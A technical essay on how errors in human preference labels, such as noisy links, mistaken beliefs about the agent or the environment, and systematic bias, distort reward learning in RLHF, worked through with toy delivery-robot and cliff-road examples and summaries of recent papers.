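At a steepness of 1, someone comparing a run that returns −10 with one that returns 1 will prefer the worse run about once in 60,000 answers. The learner can infer the size of the loss only from how rare these errors are. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues' contractors took, 60,000 answers would take 50 to 83 hours and contain one error on average. Estimating the rate reasonably well would require perhaps ten errors, or 600,000 answers about a single pair. At a steepness of 10, errors would be so rare that no feasible number of answers would include one.

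A panel of 1,000 people would be unanimous about such a pair 98% of the time. A unanimous vote would imply an infinite difference, so ZPG limits how close to 0 or 1 a vote share can be. In their simulations, Zhang and Ying set the limits at 0.001 and 0.999, so no pair can count for more than 6.9 points. The estimate for the risky action would then be 0.09 − 0.69 = −0.60, which understates the gap but has the right sign. If the risky action's win were worth 2 instead of 1.1, however, the estimate would put that action ahead by 0.21 points, when it would still be worse than the safe one by 0.2.

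The theory uses a wider limit, the probability of dissent at the largest possible difference. This avoids cutting off real losses, but it treats a unanimous panel as evidence of the worst possible loss. A panel of 1,000 is also unanimous about 70% of the time when the difference is 8 points, so the learner would often mistake that difference for a much larger one.

Zhang and Ying prove that the average error in a pair's estimated return difference is at most

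L × √(2 log M / M) + 2H / M²

where L is the steepest slope of the inverse link function within the limits. They treat L as a constant, but for the logistic curve it grows exponentially with the range of returns. In the safe and risky example, where H is 11.1, L is about 66,000, and bringing the guaranteed error down to one point would take more than 200 billion answers per pair. This is a worst-case figure, and hundreds of thousands would probably do, but the learner needs them again for each new pair.

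In Zhang and Ying's simulations, 1,000 artificial judges compared 1,000 pairs in each of 1,000 rounds of training, giving a billion answers in total. Cutting the panel to 200 judges did little harm to the final policy, although performance fluctuated more during training. This suggests that ZPG can work with far fewer answers than the theory requires, at least in a small grid world. They still list the number of human queries as a limitation, and suggest replacing people with AI judges or reusing answers from earlier rounds.

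ZPG also depends on having the right link function. In the later Sign-SZPO experiments, Zhang and Ying gave ZPG a logistic link function when the simulated judges followed a linear one. Its average return on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was 1,346, compared with 1,734 when the link function was correct. Sign-SZPO, which needs no link function, scored 1,542 and 1,589 in the same two conditions. ZPG still learned useful behaviour because it usually identified the better policy, even when it misestimated the size of the difference. The safe and risky actions are harder to compare, because determining which is better requires estimating the size of a rare loss correctly.

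Even careless answers can hide the size of the loss. Suppose one answer in ten is a pure guess, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. At least 5% of the votes will then go to the worse run, however bad it is. A learner that ignores the guessing will infer from those votes a loss of only 2.9 points. A learner that allows for it must detect an excess of 0.0015 percentage points over the 5%, and would need about 200 million answers for that excess to equal the typical sampling error.

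Runs of intermediate quality can greatly reduce the number of answers needed to measure a large difference. Suppose the agent can also produce runs that divide the 11 points into five steps of 2.2. People with a steepness of 1 would pick the worse run about one time in ten at each step, and 200 answers per step would measure the whole difference to within about half a point. A reward model can combine comparisons in this way because it gives each run a score that must fit all its comparisons at once, whereas ZPG handles each pair separately. But the agent must be able to produce the intermediate runs, and it can't with the safe and risky actions because neither has an outcome between 1 and −10.

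## What the oracle assumes the agent will do next

The owner of the delivery robot has so far compared whole runs, but many labellers see only a clip of a run. A labeller who cares about the outcome has to guess what the agent does after the clip ends, and her guess depends on how capable she thinks the agent is.

Dandekar and colleagues illustrate this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road well away from it. Suppose arriving earns 20 points, each minute subtracts 1 point, and going over the edge makes the run's total −100. The short road takes four minutes and the long road takes ten. The labeller sees the first two minutes of each drive, and the cliff begins just after the short-road clip ends.

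A perfect driver scores 16 on the short road and 10 on the long one. A clumsy driver steers over the edge on one short-road trip in ten, so its average there is

0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × (−100) = 4.4

while the long road still gives it 10. The short road is better only for a driver whose chance of going over the edge is below about 5%, and nothing in the two clips shows which kind of driver this is.

### Three scores for the same clip

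To predict a labeller's choice between two clips, a preference model gives each clip a score and puts the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula. The *summed-reward* model, which many papers call partial return, adds up the rewards inside the clip:

score = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Both clips show two minutes of uneventful driving, so both score −2 and the labeller has no preference.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes *regret* instead, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available:

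regret = Σ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

A clip with only optimal actions has zero regret, and the labeller tends to prefer the clip with less regret. At the fork, V* is 16 and the long road has a Q* of 10, so the long-road clip has a regret of 6 and the short-road clip has none.

The *belief-based* model of Dandekar and colleagues replaces the optimal policy with π_belief, the policy that the labeller imagines the agent will follow after training:

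score = Σ A^π_belief(sₜ, aₜ)

where A is the advantage. If the labeller imagines a perfect driver, this gives the same answer as the regret model. If she imagines the clumsy driver, the short road scores 5.6 points less than the long one.

| Preference model | Short road's lead in score | How often the labeller prefers the short road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summed reward | 0 | 50% |
| Regret | 6 | 99.8% |
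| Belief-based, expecting the clumsy driver | −5.6 | 0.4% |

Summed reward and regret agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end, and each action has only one possible result, because there is then no later reward to estimate and no luck to account for. When chance plays a part, they can disagree even about whole runs. Suppose the delivery robot always goes round a shut gate, and its owner knows this. Taking the canal path is then the best decision, so a canal run has zero regret whether or not the gate was open, and a main-road run has a regret of 0.4. The regret model predicts that she prefers the canal run 60% of the time in either case, while the summed-reward model predicts 73% if the gate was open and 12% if it was shut.

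Regret labels therefore avoid the problem with rare bad outcomes, because they depend on how good the decision was, not on how it happened to turn out. But to give them, the owner has to know the action values. If she wrongly believes that the robot waits at a shut gate, she will value the canal path at 2.8 instead of 3.4 and prefer it to the road only 45% of the time.

### Which future people have in mind

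People seem to consider what will happen after a clip ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of two clips, one of a car speeding towards a brick wall and one of a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher summed reward because it ends before the crash, but most viewers would probably prefer the second.

The same study collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who learned to drive a van around a grid and then compared short clips of the van. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. The regret model predicted people's choices with an average negative log-likelihood of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made, so regret fits better than summed reward, but neither predicts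 individual choices well. When the difference in summed reward was held at −1 or −2, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

These results do not show that people assume a perfect agent, because someone who expected a competent but imperfect one would also care where a clip ended. The subjects had driven the van themselves, and the experiment did not vary what they believed about the agent.

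Older research suggests that people use the agent's current behaviour as their baseline. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) models the score a trainer gives each action during learning as that action's advantage under the agent's current policy. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) explains that trainers tend to reward a decision that improves on the agent's recent ones and punish one that is worse. Such a trainer would give the canal path +0.2 while the delivery robot was choosing its path by coin toss, and 0 once the robot always took the canal path. The 2021 paper proves that a learning algorithm designed for this kind of feedback still converges.

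Dandekar and colleagues suggest three policies that labellers might imagine the agent following, but do not settle which one they use: the agent's apparent current policy, the policy they expect based on similar agents, or their estimate of the best policy such an agent could achieve. A labeller who imagines the best achievable policy could label the clumsy car very differently from one who imagines its current policy.

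### What a wrong belief costs

Suppose the labeller expects the agent to drive perfectly, but it is clumsy. She prefers the short road, so the agent learns to take it. Its average return is 4.4 instead of 10, and it drives off the cliff on one trip in ten. Asking her again would not help, because she would give the same answer 99.8% of the time.

The opposite mistake also loses points. If she expects a clumsy driver and the agent is perfect, the car takes the long road and gets 10 points instead of 16. This loss of 6 points is slightly larger than the clumsy car's loss of 5.6, although it comes from slow journeys and not from falls off the cliff.

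Dandekar and colleagues point out that an agent's future choices can be a risk to the labeller even if the agent makes them deterministically, because her label affects which way the car turns at the fork but she cannot steer it once it reaches the cliff.

For a fixed set of clips to compare, the oracle's belief about what the agent will do next is *ideal* if labels based on it lead to the best policy that training could produce from those clips. Assuming optimal behaviour is ideal when noiseless labels are unlimited and the agent can represent any policy, but it may not be when labels are limited or noisy, or when the agent can't represent every policy.

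The *agent-labeller disagreement*, δ, is the difference between the action value under the ideal belief and the one under the labeller's actual belief, for a given state and action. The June 2025 version of their paper has a theorem stating that a disagreement at one state-action pair costs a limited amount of return:

J(policy from the labeller's belief) ≥ J(policy from the ideal belief) − δ / (1 − γ)

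J is a policy's value, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's weight by γ for each step it lies in the future. For δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the maximum loss is 0.1/0.01 = 10. If the agent can earn between 0 and 1 point per step, its discounted return cannot exceed 100, so a disagreement of a tenth of a point could reduce the return by a tenth of its largest possible value.

The theorem makes strong assumptions: the labels contain no noise, each clip shows a single transition, the policy is *tabular* (it has a separate entry for each state), and training produces a deterministic policy that obeys every label. Because each state has its own entry, a wrong label about one cliff road can't affect the car's choices on any other road. If the policy were a neural network, the wrong label might also change the car's choices on similar-looking roads.

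### A gap in the proof

The two trained policies differ in only one state, so the loss is the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted, multiplied by how much worse the new action is there. That number of visits can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), and the proof assumes that the difference between the actions is at most δ.

This last step conflates two kinds of action value. The disagreement δ compares action values under two beliefs, but the loss depends on action values under the policy the agent follows after training. These need not match, because an ideal belief only has to produce labels that lead to the best policy, and the action values under such a belief can still be badly wrong.

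The delivery robot provides a counterexample. Let γ be 0.99, count each leg of the journey as one step, and let q be the probability with which the owner thinks the robot goes round a shut gate instead of waiting. She makes two comparisons: going round against waiting at the shut gate, and the canal path against the road at the depot. Going round is better whatever q is, so the trained robot will always do it. At the depot, she values the road at 3 and the canal path at

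−1 + 0.99 × [ 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (2q − (1 − q)) ] = 2.762 + 0.594q

If q is 0.401, she values the canal path at just above 3 and prefers it to the road, so the robot learns the best policy. That makes 0.401 an ideal belief, even though the robot will go round every time. If q is 0.400, she values the canal path at just below 3 and prefers the road. The two beliefs disagree by about 0.0006 at a single state-action pair, so the theorem limits the loss to 0.06. But the canal path is really worth 3.356 to a robot that always goes round, so the actual loss is 0.356, about six times the limit.

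The theorem holds if the ideal labeller imagines exactly the policy that training will produce. In this example that means q = 1, which raises the disagreement to 0.356 and the limit to about 36. This limit is valid but a hundred times too large, because the robot visits the depot only once per run. A limit like this is close to the true loss only when the agent keeps returning to the state where the disagreement occurs.

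### Obeying the labels or planning with them

The theorem concerns an agent that follows each label. The same mistaken belief may do less harm if the agent instead turns the labels into scores and uses those scores to plan.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what an algorithm learns when it assumes that labels follow summed reward but they actually follow regret. The scores it fits are then optimal advantages, which are zero for the best actions and negative for all others. An agent that treats these scores as rewards gets the largest total by taking only the best actions. With an exact fit, it therefore finds the right policy even though the algorithm's assumption about the labels is wrong. The paper suggests this may be why the summed-reward assumption works well in practice despite describing people poorly.

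The same arithmetic can correct a mistaken belief about the agent. Return to the undiscounted robot, with an owner who thinks it waits at a shut gate. She values the canal path at 2.8 and the road at 3. At the gate, she values going round at 2 and waiting at −1, so going round scores 3 points more than the behaviour she expects. A robot that obeyed her label at the depot would take the road. A robot that recovered the sizes of her preferences and planned a whole run would give the canal path

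2.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.4

which is its true value. Her low opinion of the robot lowers the score at the depot and raises the score for going round by a matching amount, so the error cancels over the whole run.

This requires labels for the later decisions as well as the first, and the labels must give the size of each preference, not only its direction. Both are hard to get for the clumsy car. An optimistic labeller would score steering over the edge 116 points below staying on the road. A learner that had this score, and the fact that it steers over the edge one time in ten, would value the short road at 16 − 0.1 × 116 = 4.4 and avoid it. But a difference of 116 points is far too large to measure by direct comparison, for the same reason that the risky action's loss is.

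### Changing the belief in simulations and in people

Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of labellers' beliefs in a simulated grid world, where they could set each belief directly and vary its distance from the ideal. The beliefs closest to the ideal typically produced the highest returns, and a labeller who assumed a perfect agent often produced a worse policy than one who expected mistakes. The simulated labellers were programmed to follow the belief-based model, so these results describe what happens if people label this way but are not evidence that they do.

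In a human study, researchers used priming to change what participants believed about the agent's capabilities, and this produced a statistically significant change in their preferences.

The result suggests that two labellers with the same goals can disagree because they expect the agent to do different things, and that developers could easily influence those expectations. Developers could make the expectations more accurate, but an impressive demonstration of the agent before labelling might make them less accurate.

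### Recording which policy made the clip

The learning algorithm can also keep a record of which policy produced each clip, as Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) do in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*. They were responding to a problem with methods such as Hejna and colleagues' contrastive preference learning (CPL), which interpret every clip as if the best policy would take over afterwards.

Suppose a labeller who knows that the clumsy driver produced both cliff-road clips prefers the long road. An algorithm that assumes perfect driving has to conclude that the long road is better for a perfect driver too. If some of the other clips come from a perfect driver and the labeller prefers the short road in those, the labels contradict each other under the algorithm's assumption, and it may attribute the difference to chance in the environment. Cho and colleagues call this *likelihood mismatch*.

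Their algorithm redefines the regret of an action as

V*(s) − Q^π(s, a)

where π is the policy on the clip's record. At the fork, the clumsy driver's regret is 16 − 4.4 = 11.6 on the short road and 16 − 10 = 6 on the long one. The algorithm therefore expects a preference for the long road in these clips, and can still conclude that a perfect driver should take the short one.

Calculating this regret normally requires the reward function, which the learner does not have. Cho and colleagues avoid needing it by assuming that the agent also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. They prove that the gap between Q* and Q^π is then proportional to a discounted measure of how much π differs from the best policy in the states it goes on to visit. The learner can estimate this measure from the two policies alone. To save computing time, the practical version looks only a limited number of steps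 ahead and reuses the clip instead of generating new runs.

Tests of the new method used six tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. In one set of tests, the clips came from a mixture of policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time, and each clip appeared in only one comparison. The new method succeeded 66% of the time on average across the six tasks, against 40% for CPL and 58% for P-IQL, which first learns a reward function. With less varied clips, the new method averaged 72%, CPL 51% and P-IQL 69%.

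Across six tasks and four kinds of dataset, Cho and colleagues' method beat CPL in 22 of 24 cases and had the highest success rate of all the methods in 14. P-IQL, which used about 16 times as many parameters, won most of the rest. Cho and colleagues' method never had the highest rate at opening a door. These results are more mixed than their claim that the method consistently outperforms the others.

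If the policy that made a clip is unknown, the algorithm can treat the clip as coming from a policy that always takes the actions shown. This reduced performance slightly when the clips were similar and substantially when they came from a mixture of policies. An agent that learns while collecting its own clips always has a correct record of which policy made each one. In that setting, the method performed about as well as PEBBLE, an established algorithm with a learned reward model, on five tasks.

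A trained network that estimated regret produced all the labels in the offline tests, so these tests can't show whether the method helps with human labels. The method also relies on labellers knowing who was driving. If the clumsy car produced the clips but the labeller imagined a perfect driver, she would prefer the short road. The algorithm would predict the opposite label from the record, and would have to fit her choice by changing its estimate of what she wants, perhaps to one in which she doesn't much mind cars going over cliffs.

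### Teaching labellers which score to use

Developers can also ask people to label in the way the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the van-driving grid world. They showed some labellers each clip's summed reward or regret, trained others to calculate it, and changed only the wording of the question for others. They had taught all the labellers the reward function so that they could check the labels against it.

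| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Did labels move towards the target? | Did the learned reward improve? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on screen | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Score on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, same task | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, it got worse |
| Training, same task | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
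| Training, new task | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly (not significant) | Yes |

The last column reports whether the learned reward more often led to near-optimal driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this from performance curves and did not test it for significance. Displaying the score is possible only in experiments, because a developer who could calculate it would already have the reward function. Training people and changing the question they are asked are practical, but the groups in those experiments were small.

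The labellers who learned to use summed reward did what the researchers asked, but the reward function learned from their labels got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame a weakness of the summed-reward model. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference between their totals. The labels would therefore be the same whether each step carried a penalty of 1 point or a bonus of 1 point. But a van with the penalty will hurry to its destination, while one with the bonus will drive around forever. Regret does not have this problem, because changing the best behaviour also changes which clips have the least regret.

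Training people to use regret did not carry over to a new task with a spaceship in place of the van. The researchers suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a new game tired people out. Those trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method than those who had learned to add up rewards. The untrained group's labels were also fairly close to the regret model already, which left less room for improvement.

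Changing the question is the easiest intervention. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people's answers towards summed reward, while asking which reflected better decision-making had little measurable effect. In a follow-up experiment, the grid had tunnels that sent the van to random places, so a good decision could lead to a bad position. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge where the van ended up, including the effect of luck. Instead, it moved their answers significantly towards regret, which ignores that luck.

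These interventions gave people no information about how well the trained agent would drive. Labellers trained to judge by regret learned to compare each clip with perfect play, so the better they followed their training, the more reliably they would choose the cliff road for the clumsy car. Labellers taught to add up the rewards in each clip would not have to guess how well the agent drives, but they would have no preference between the two roads.

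## What the oracle believes about how the environment responds

A labeller can know exactly how an agent chooses and still mislead it if she is wrong about how the environment will respond. Suppose the delivery robot has two owners, Asha and Bram. Both want quick deliveries, and both know that the robot always takes the fastest route from wherever it is. But Asha thinks a shut gate opens as soon as the robot rings the bell, while Bram knows that nobody answers the bell and the robot has to take the road instead.

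Asha and Bram compare two clips, each showing the first five minutes of a trip. In one, the robot gets halfway along the main road. In the other, it takes the canal path and reaches a shut gate. The robot loses 1 point in each clip, so a labeller who only added up the rewards would have no preference. But Asha thinks the robot at the gate has almost arrived, while Bram thinks it still has fifteen minutes to go.

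### The guess at the end of a clip

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that a person judging an unfinished run adds to the reward so far a guess about what the final state is worth. They call the total the *bootstrapped return*:

score = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

The sum covers the steps in the clip, s_T is the clip's final state, and V is the labeller's own, possibly wrong, estimate of the reward still to come. The difference between two clips' scores goes into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual.

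The two owners disagree only about the gate. Both value the halfway point on the road at 4, because the robot has five more minutes to drive before it earns 5 points.

| Owner | Guess for the shut gate | Canal clip's score | Road clip's score | How often the owner prefers the canal clip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asha | 5 | 4 | 3 | 73% |
| Bram | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12% |

An error in the guess changes the score by the same amount. Asha overvalues the gate by 3 points, which turns a 2-point deficit for the canal clip into a 1-point lead. A learner that assumes summed reward can attribute this only to the reward function. Although Asha and Bram want the same thing, it infers that Asha likes the canal's first stretch 1 point more than the road's and that Bram likes it 2 points less.

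### Means mistaken for ends

Bram's beliefs are correct, yet the learner still gets his goals wrong, because it infers that he dislikes canals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves a general version of this. Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states together, and labels are unlimited. If the labels follow bootstrapped return, a learner that assumes summed reward will give each state a reward equal to the oracle's guess of its value, plus a constant. The two steps start in the same state, so they differ only in the oracle's guess about where they end, and the learner records that guess as reward.

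*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) similarly criticizes inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from her actions. Someone who gets a flu shot to avoid the flu may appear to find vaccination rewarding in itself.

This confusion can ruin a policy even when the labeller's guesses are accurate. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state example, which could describe a robot that waits at its depot for orders. An order arrives once in 100 steps and takes the robot to a customer's door. The robot loses 1 point for each step it stands at the door. When it hands over the parcel, it earns 20 points and goes back to waiting. The best policy is to hand over every parcel immediately, which earns 0.19 points per step on average.

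Relative to the depot, the doorstep has a value of 18.6 and the handover a value of 19.8. A robot that treats these values as rewards will stand at the door forever, because it appears to earn 18.6 points per step there. It actually loses 1 point per step, the worst possible average here. A much smaller error would have the same effect. If the learner gave the doorstep a reward of 1 and got everything else right, standing there would appear to earn 1 point per step, compared with 0.21 for making deliveries.

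Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in an earlier experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward function stopped at the top of a ladder on its way to a key and stayed there. They expect this problem wherever the rewarding state is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. Exact advantages don't cause this problem, because each step's score subtracts the value of the state it started from.

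### Fitting the guess separately

Marklund and Van Roy address this by fitting two functions to the labels, one for the reward and one for the guess. The learner then discards the guess and plans with the reward and its own knowledge of the environment, so it doesn't have to find out why Asha values the gate so highly.

The argument rests on two axioms. The first is that the labeller's preferences between complete futures, including gambles over them, follow some reward function. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following the first clip to the one she imagines following the other. She must imagine every future with the same policy and transition probabilities, though both can be wrong. The world she imagines must also settle into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts.

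That last condition excludes a labeller who thinks some mistakes are permanent, such as a robot ending up in the canal and staying there. Marklund and Van Roy relax the restriction by adding fictitious states and actions to the model. A fictitious final step that gave the labeller's guess as a one-time reward would cover the robot in the canal, as long as the guess was finite.

Under these axioms, some reward function and some guess together reproduce all the labeller's preferences between clips. In any such pair, the reward function ranks complete futures as she does. The guess counts only once, however long the clip, while rewards keep accumulating, so a mistaken guess can't distort the reward. The theorem assumes the learner knows her preference between every two clips, of any length and from any starting state.

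Marklund and Van Roy also consider a learner that assumes the wrong kind of label. The table shows whether the learner recovers the labeller's goals from unlimited data.

| Labels follow | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if the labeller's beliefs are correct | Only if the labeller's beliefs are correct | Only if the labeller's beliefs are correct |
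| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

A learner can safely assume that people judge clips by bootstrapped return even if they really use summed reward, because it can set every guess about a final state's value to zero. Assuming summed reward when people really use bootstrapped return can mislead the learner. Suppose the worse of two actions earns 0 and its clip ends in a state worth 1, while the better action earns 0.5 and its clip ends in a state worth −1. The labeller will prefer the worse action's clip 82% of the time, because its bootstrapped return is 1.5 higher. If the learner sees enough pairs like this, it will rank the two actions the wrong way round, even if the labeller's guesses are accurate.

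The row for regret shows the remedy's main weakness, since regret described people's choices better than summed reward did in the van-driving study. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a labeller judges a robot at the left edge of a grid. She thinks that leaving on the left brings it back on the right, near a treasure, but the clip shows it pushing against a wall. If she judges by bootstrapped return, she values the square where the robot actually ended up. If she judges by regret, she gives the move credit for the shortcut she believes in, regardless of what the clip shows, and all three learners then infer that pushing against the wall is a good idea.

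### Two simulated people and a small grid

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a grid of 25 squares. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One knew the walls were solid, while the other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so valued all the corners highly. Both simulated people compared random walks of three squares and chose between them by bootstrapped return, with logistic noise.

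The learner recovered nearly the same reward function from either person's labels. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, that would take 12 to 21 hours for 25 squares. A neural network might need fewer labels per state because it can generalise between similar states, but the experiment used a separate number for each square.

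The researchers had made the task harder by removing pairs that ended in the same square, where the guess is the same on both sides and cancels out. When they instead required both sides of a pair to end in the same square, learning was faster. The benefit grew when they multiplied one simulated person's guesses by two, four and eight, because large guesses otherwise slow learning considerably. The simulated people were built to use bootstrapped return, so the experiment shows that the method can recover goals from such labels, but not that real people produce them.

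### When a goal and a belief fit the same label

Asha's preference for the canal clip has at least two explanations. She may care only about speed and think the gate will open. Or she may know that the gate stays shut but enjoy seeing the robot by the canal, which makes the first stretch worth 3 extra points to her. The clip then scores −1 + 3 + 2 = 4, the same as before. Repeating the question would never show which explanation is correct.

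Comparing complete deliveries would help show whether Asha cares only about speed or enjoys the canal. In one run, the agent goes by the canal, finds the gate shut and takes the detour. In the other, it takes the main road. Both runs end with the parcel delivered, so Asha doesn't have to guess what happens next. She will prefer the canal run 12% of the time if she cares only about speed, and 73% of the time if she enjoys the canal.

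The learner could also ask about the oracle's guess directly, by asking whether she would rather the robot were at the shut gate or halfway along the road. She will choose the gate 73% of the time if she expects it to open, and 12% of the time if she knows it won't. Marklund and Van Roy's definition allows this question, because a clip can consist of a single state.

One ambiguity remains if every pair starts in the same state and rewards can depend on where a step ends. The learner could add 3 points to the step that reaches the shut gate, subtract 3 from every step that leaves it, and lower the guess there by 3. This would not change any score or the total for any complete delivery, so the robot would still choose the right route.

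These tests work only if Asha's guess stays the same throughout. If she learns from the clips that nobody answers the bell, her early and late labels will reflect different guesses. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending their work to model this kind of learning.

### Inferring the mistaken model itself

Earlier researchers tried to reconstruct what people believed about the environment. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assumed that a person who acts badly may be acting sensibly given how she thinks the environment works. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities that would make her actions nearly optimal on tasks with known rewards. It can then use these probabilities to interpret her actions on tasks with unknown rewards.

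Many different beliefs about how the environment responds can explain the same actions. With only one task, the algorithm could conclude that the person expects every action to take them straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore looked for one set of beliefs that explained the person's actions across several tasks with different goals, and sometimes also assumed that those beliefs resembled reality. In a simulated grid, their method first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards. A method that inferred the rewards and beliefs together did much worse, though still better than chance.

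Twelve people also played *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. They behaved as if the game ran more slowly than it did. When software changed each command to produce the effect the player seemed to expect, players crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This shows that the inferred model of players' expectations was useful, though players who understood the game's speed but couldn't react in time might have behaved in much the same way.

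*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) infers a rater's rewards and beliefs together from ratings of a robot's behaviour. In one simulation, the rater thought the commands for up and down were swapped. Methods that assumed the rater's beliefs were correct learned the reverse of the true rewards, while Gong and Zhang's method recovered the right pattern.

They then asked people to rate a robot that fetched coffee and could use an umbrella in the rain, at the risk of spilling the coffee. Twelve valid responses were about a humanoid robot and twelve were about a wheeled one. People expected the humanoid to spill more, although the researchers had made it spill less. They also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. The new method found the same difference, while a version that assumed people's beliefs were correct found the reverse. The groups were small, but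 the example shows how a robot's appearance could affect what a learner infers about people's preferences.

Gong and Zhang acknowledge that inferring beliefs as well as rewards makes the ambiguity worse. Their method resolves it with prior assumptions about which rewards and beliefs are likely, so its answer can depend on those assumptions when the ratings alone don't determine it.

If the oracle is only slightly wrong about how the environment responds, the inferred reward may be only slightly wrong too. In the simulations of *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), some demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, and the error in the inferred reward was small when this barely changed their behaviour. But even a small error in the reward can produce a bad policy, as it does for the robot on the doorstep.

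### Plans and recordings

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) have since run a randomised trial to test whether people's beliefs about the environment change their feedback. They asked 211 people, mostly undergraduates, to help a cartoon elf plan routes to a cookie across maps full of holes. They told some that the ground was stable and others that the elf could slip into a hole from a neighbouring tile. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf move.

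People who thought the ground was stable gave feedback closer to the best routes for stable ground. The total shift was about one standard deviation, and their ratings of the risk accounted for between a third and a little over half of it. The researchers found no evidence that the effect depended on whether people compared routes, corrected them or placed obstacles to interrupt them. They doubt that watching the elf would always correct a mistaken belief, because someone who fears the ice may stop the elf before finding out that the ice is safe.

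The trial also shows a limit to comparing clips that end in the same state. The elf's routes all led to the cookie, so under bootstrapped return, people's guesses about the value of the end state should have cancelled, and their beliefs about slipping should have made no difference. Those beliefs did matter, because people were judging plans that might go wrong rather than recordings of what had happened. Someone watching a recording of a safe walk past a hole might also rate it lower because she thought a fall was likely, but Shaheen and colleagues did not test this.

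## Why more labellers do not average the error away

Whether asking more people makes up for one unreliable labeller depends on why the labels are wrong. When the robot's two owners compare the canal clip, which ends at the shut gate, with the main-road clip, Bram prefers the canal clip 12% of the time, and Asha, who wrongly expects the gate to open, prefers it 73% of the time.

### Slips, shared misunderstandings and ambiguity

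Bram's occasional votes for the canal clip are random slips. If 100 people with his beliefs judge the pair, the canal clip's share of the votes will typically be within about 3 percentage points of 12%. With 10,000 people, it will typically be within about 0.3 percentage points. With enough votes, the learner can therefore estimate the true 2-point difference between the clips to any desired precision.

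If ten thousand labellers shared Asha's misunderstanding, their vote would settle at 73%, and the learner would become ever more certain of a 1-point lead that doesn't exist. If only one labeller in five shared it, the vote would settle at 24%, and the learner would infer a difference of 1.1 points instead of 2. Adding labellers won't correct this estimate as long as one in five is mistaken.

Labels can also be ambiguous, meaning that they are all correct but fit more than one goal. For instance, if labellers compare clips of equal length by total reward, their labels fit a constant penalty per step as well as a constant bonus. A million such labels would not distinguish the two, but a few comparisons between clips of different lengths could.

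People often call all three of these noise, but averaging removes only the slips. (Even slips can mislead a learner that takes majority votes on single runs, when one policy has a rare, heavy loss.)

### A budget for being wrong

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much systematic error a learner can tolerate. In each of K training episodes, the agent runs its current policy and a fixed reference policy once each, and each of M sources labels one of the two runs as preferred. A source can be a person, a language model or a simple rule.

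An ideal oracle would prefer the agent's run in episode k with probability p*ₖ, which depends on the true returns through a known link function. Source m prefers it with probability pₖᵐ. The *imperfection budget*, ω, limits each source's total deviation:

Σ | pₖᵐ − p*ₖ | ≤ ω

where the sum is over all K episodes. The limit must hold for every source, whatever policies the agent runs. Once the two runs are fixed, the sources' slips are independent of each other, so anything systematic counts towards ω.

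Each policy has some chance of producing a run that the ideal oracle prefers to a reference run. The agent's *regret* is the best policy's chance minus that of the policy used, summed over the K episodes. The best policy here is the one with the highest chance, which may not be the one with the highest average return.

Ignoring constants, logarithms and the complexity of the reward function, Shi and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret is at most

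√(K/M) + ω

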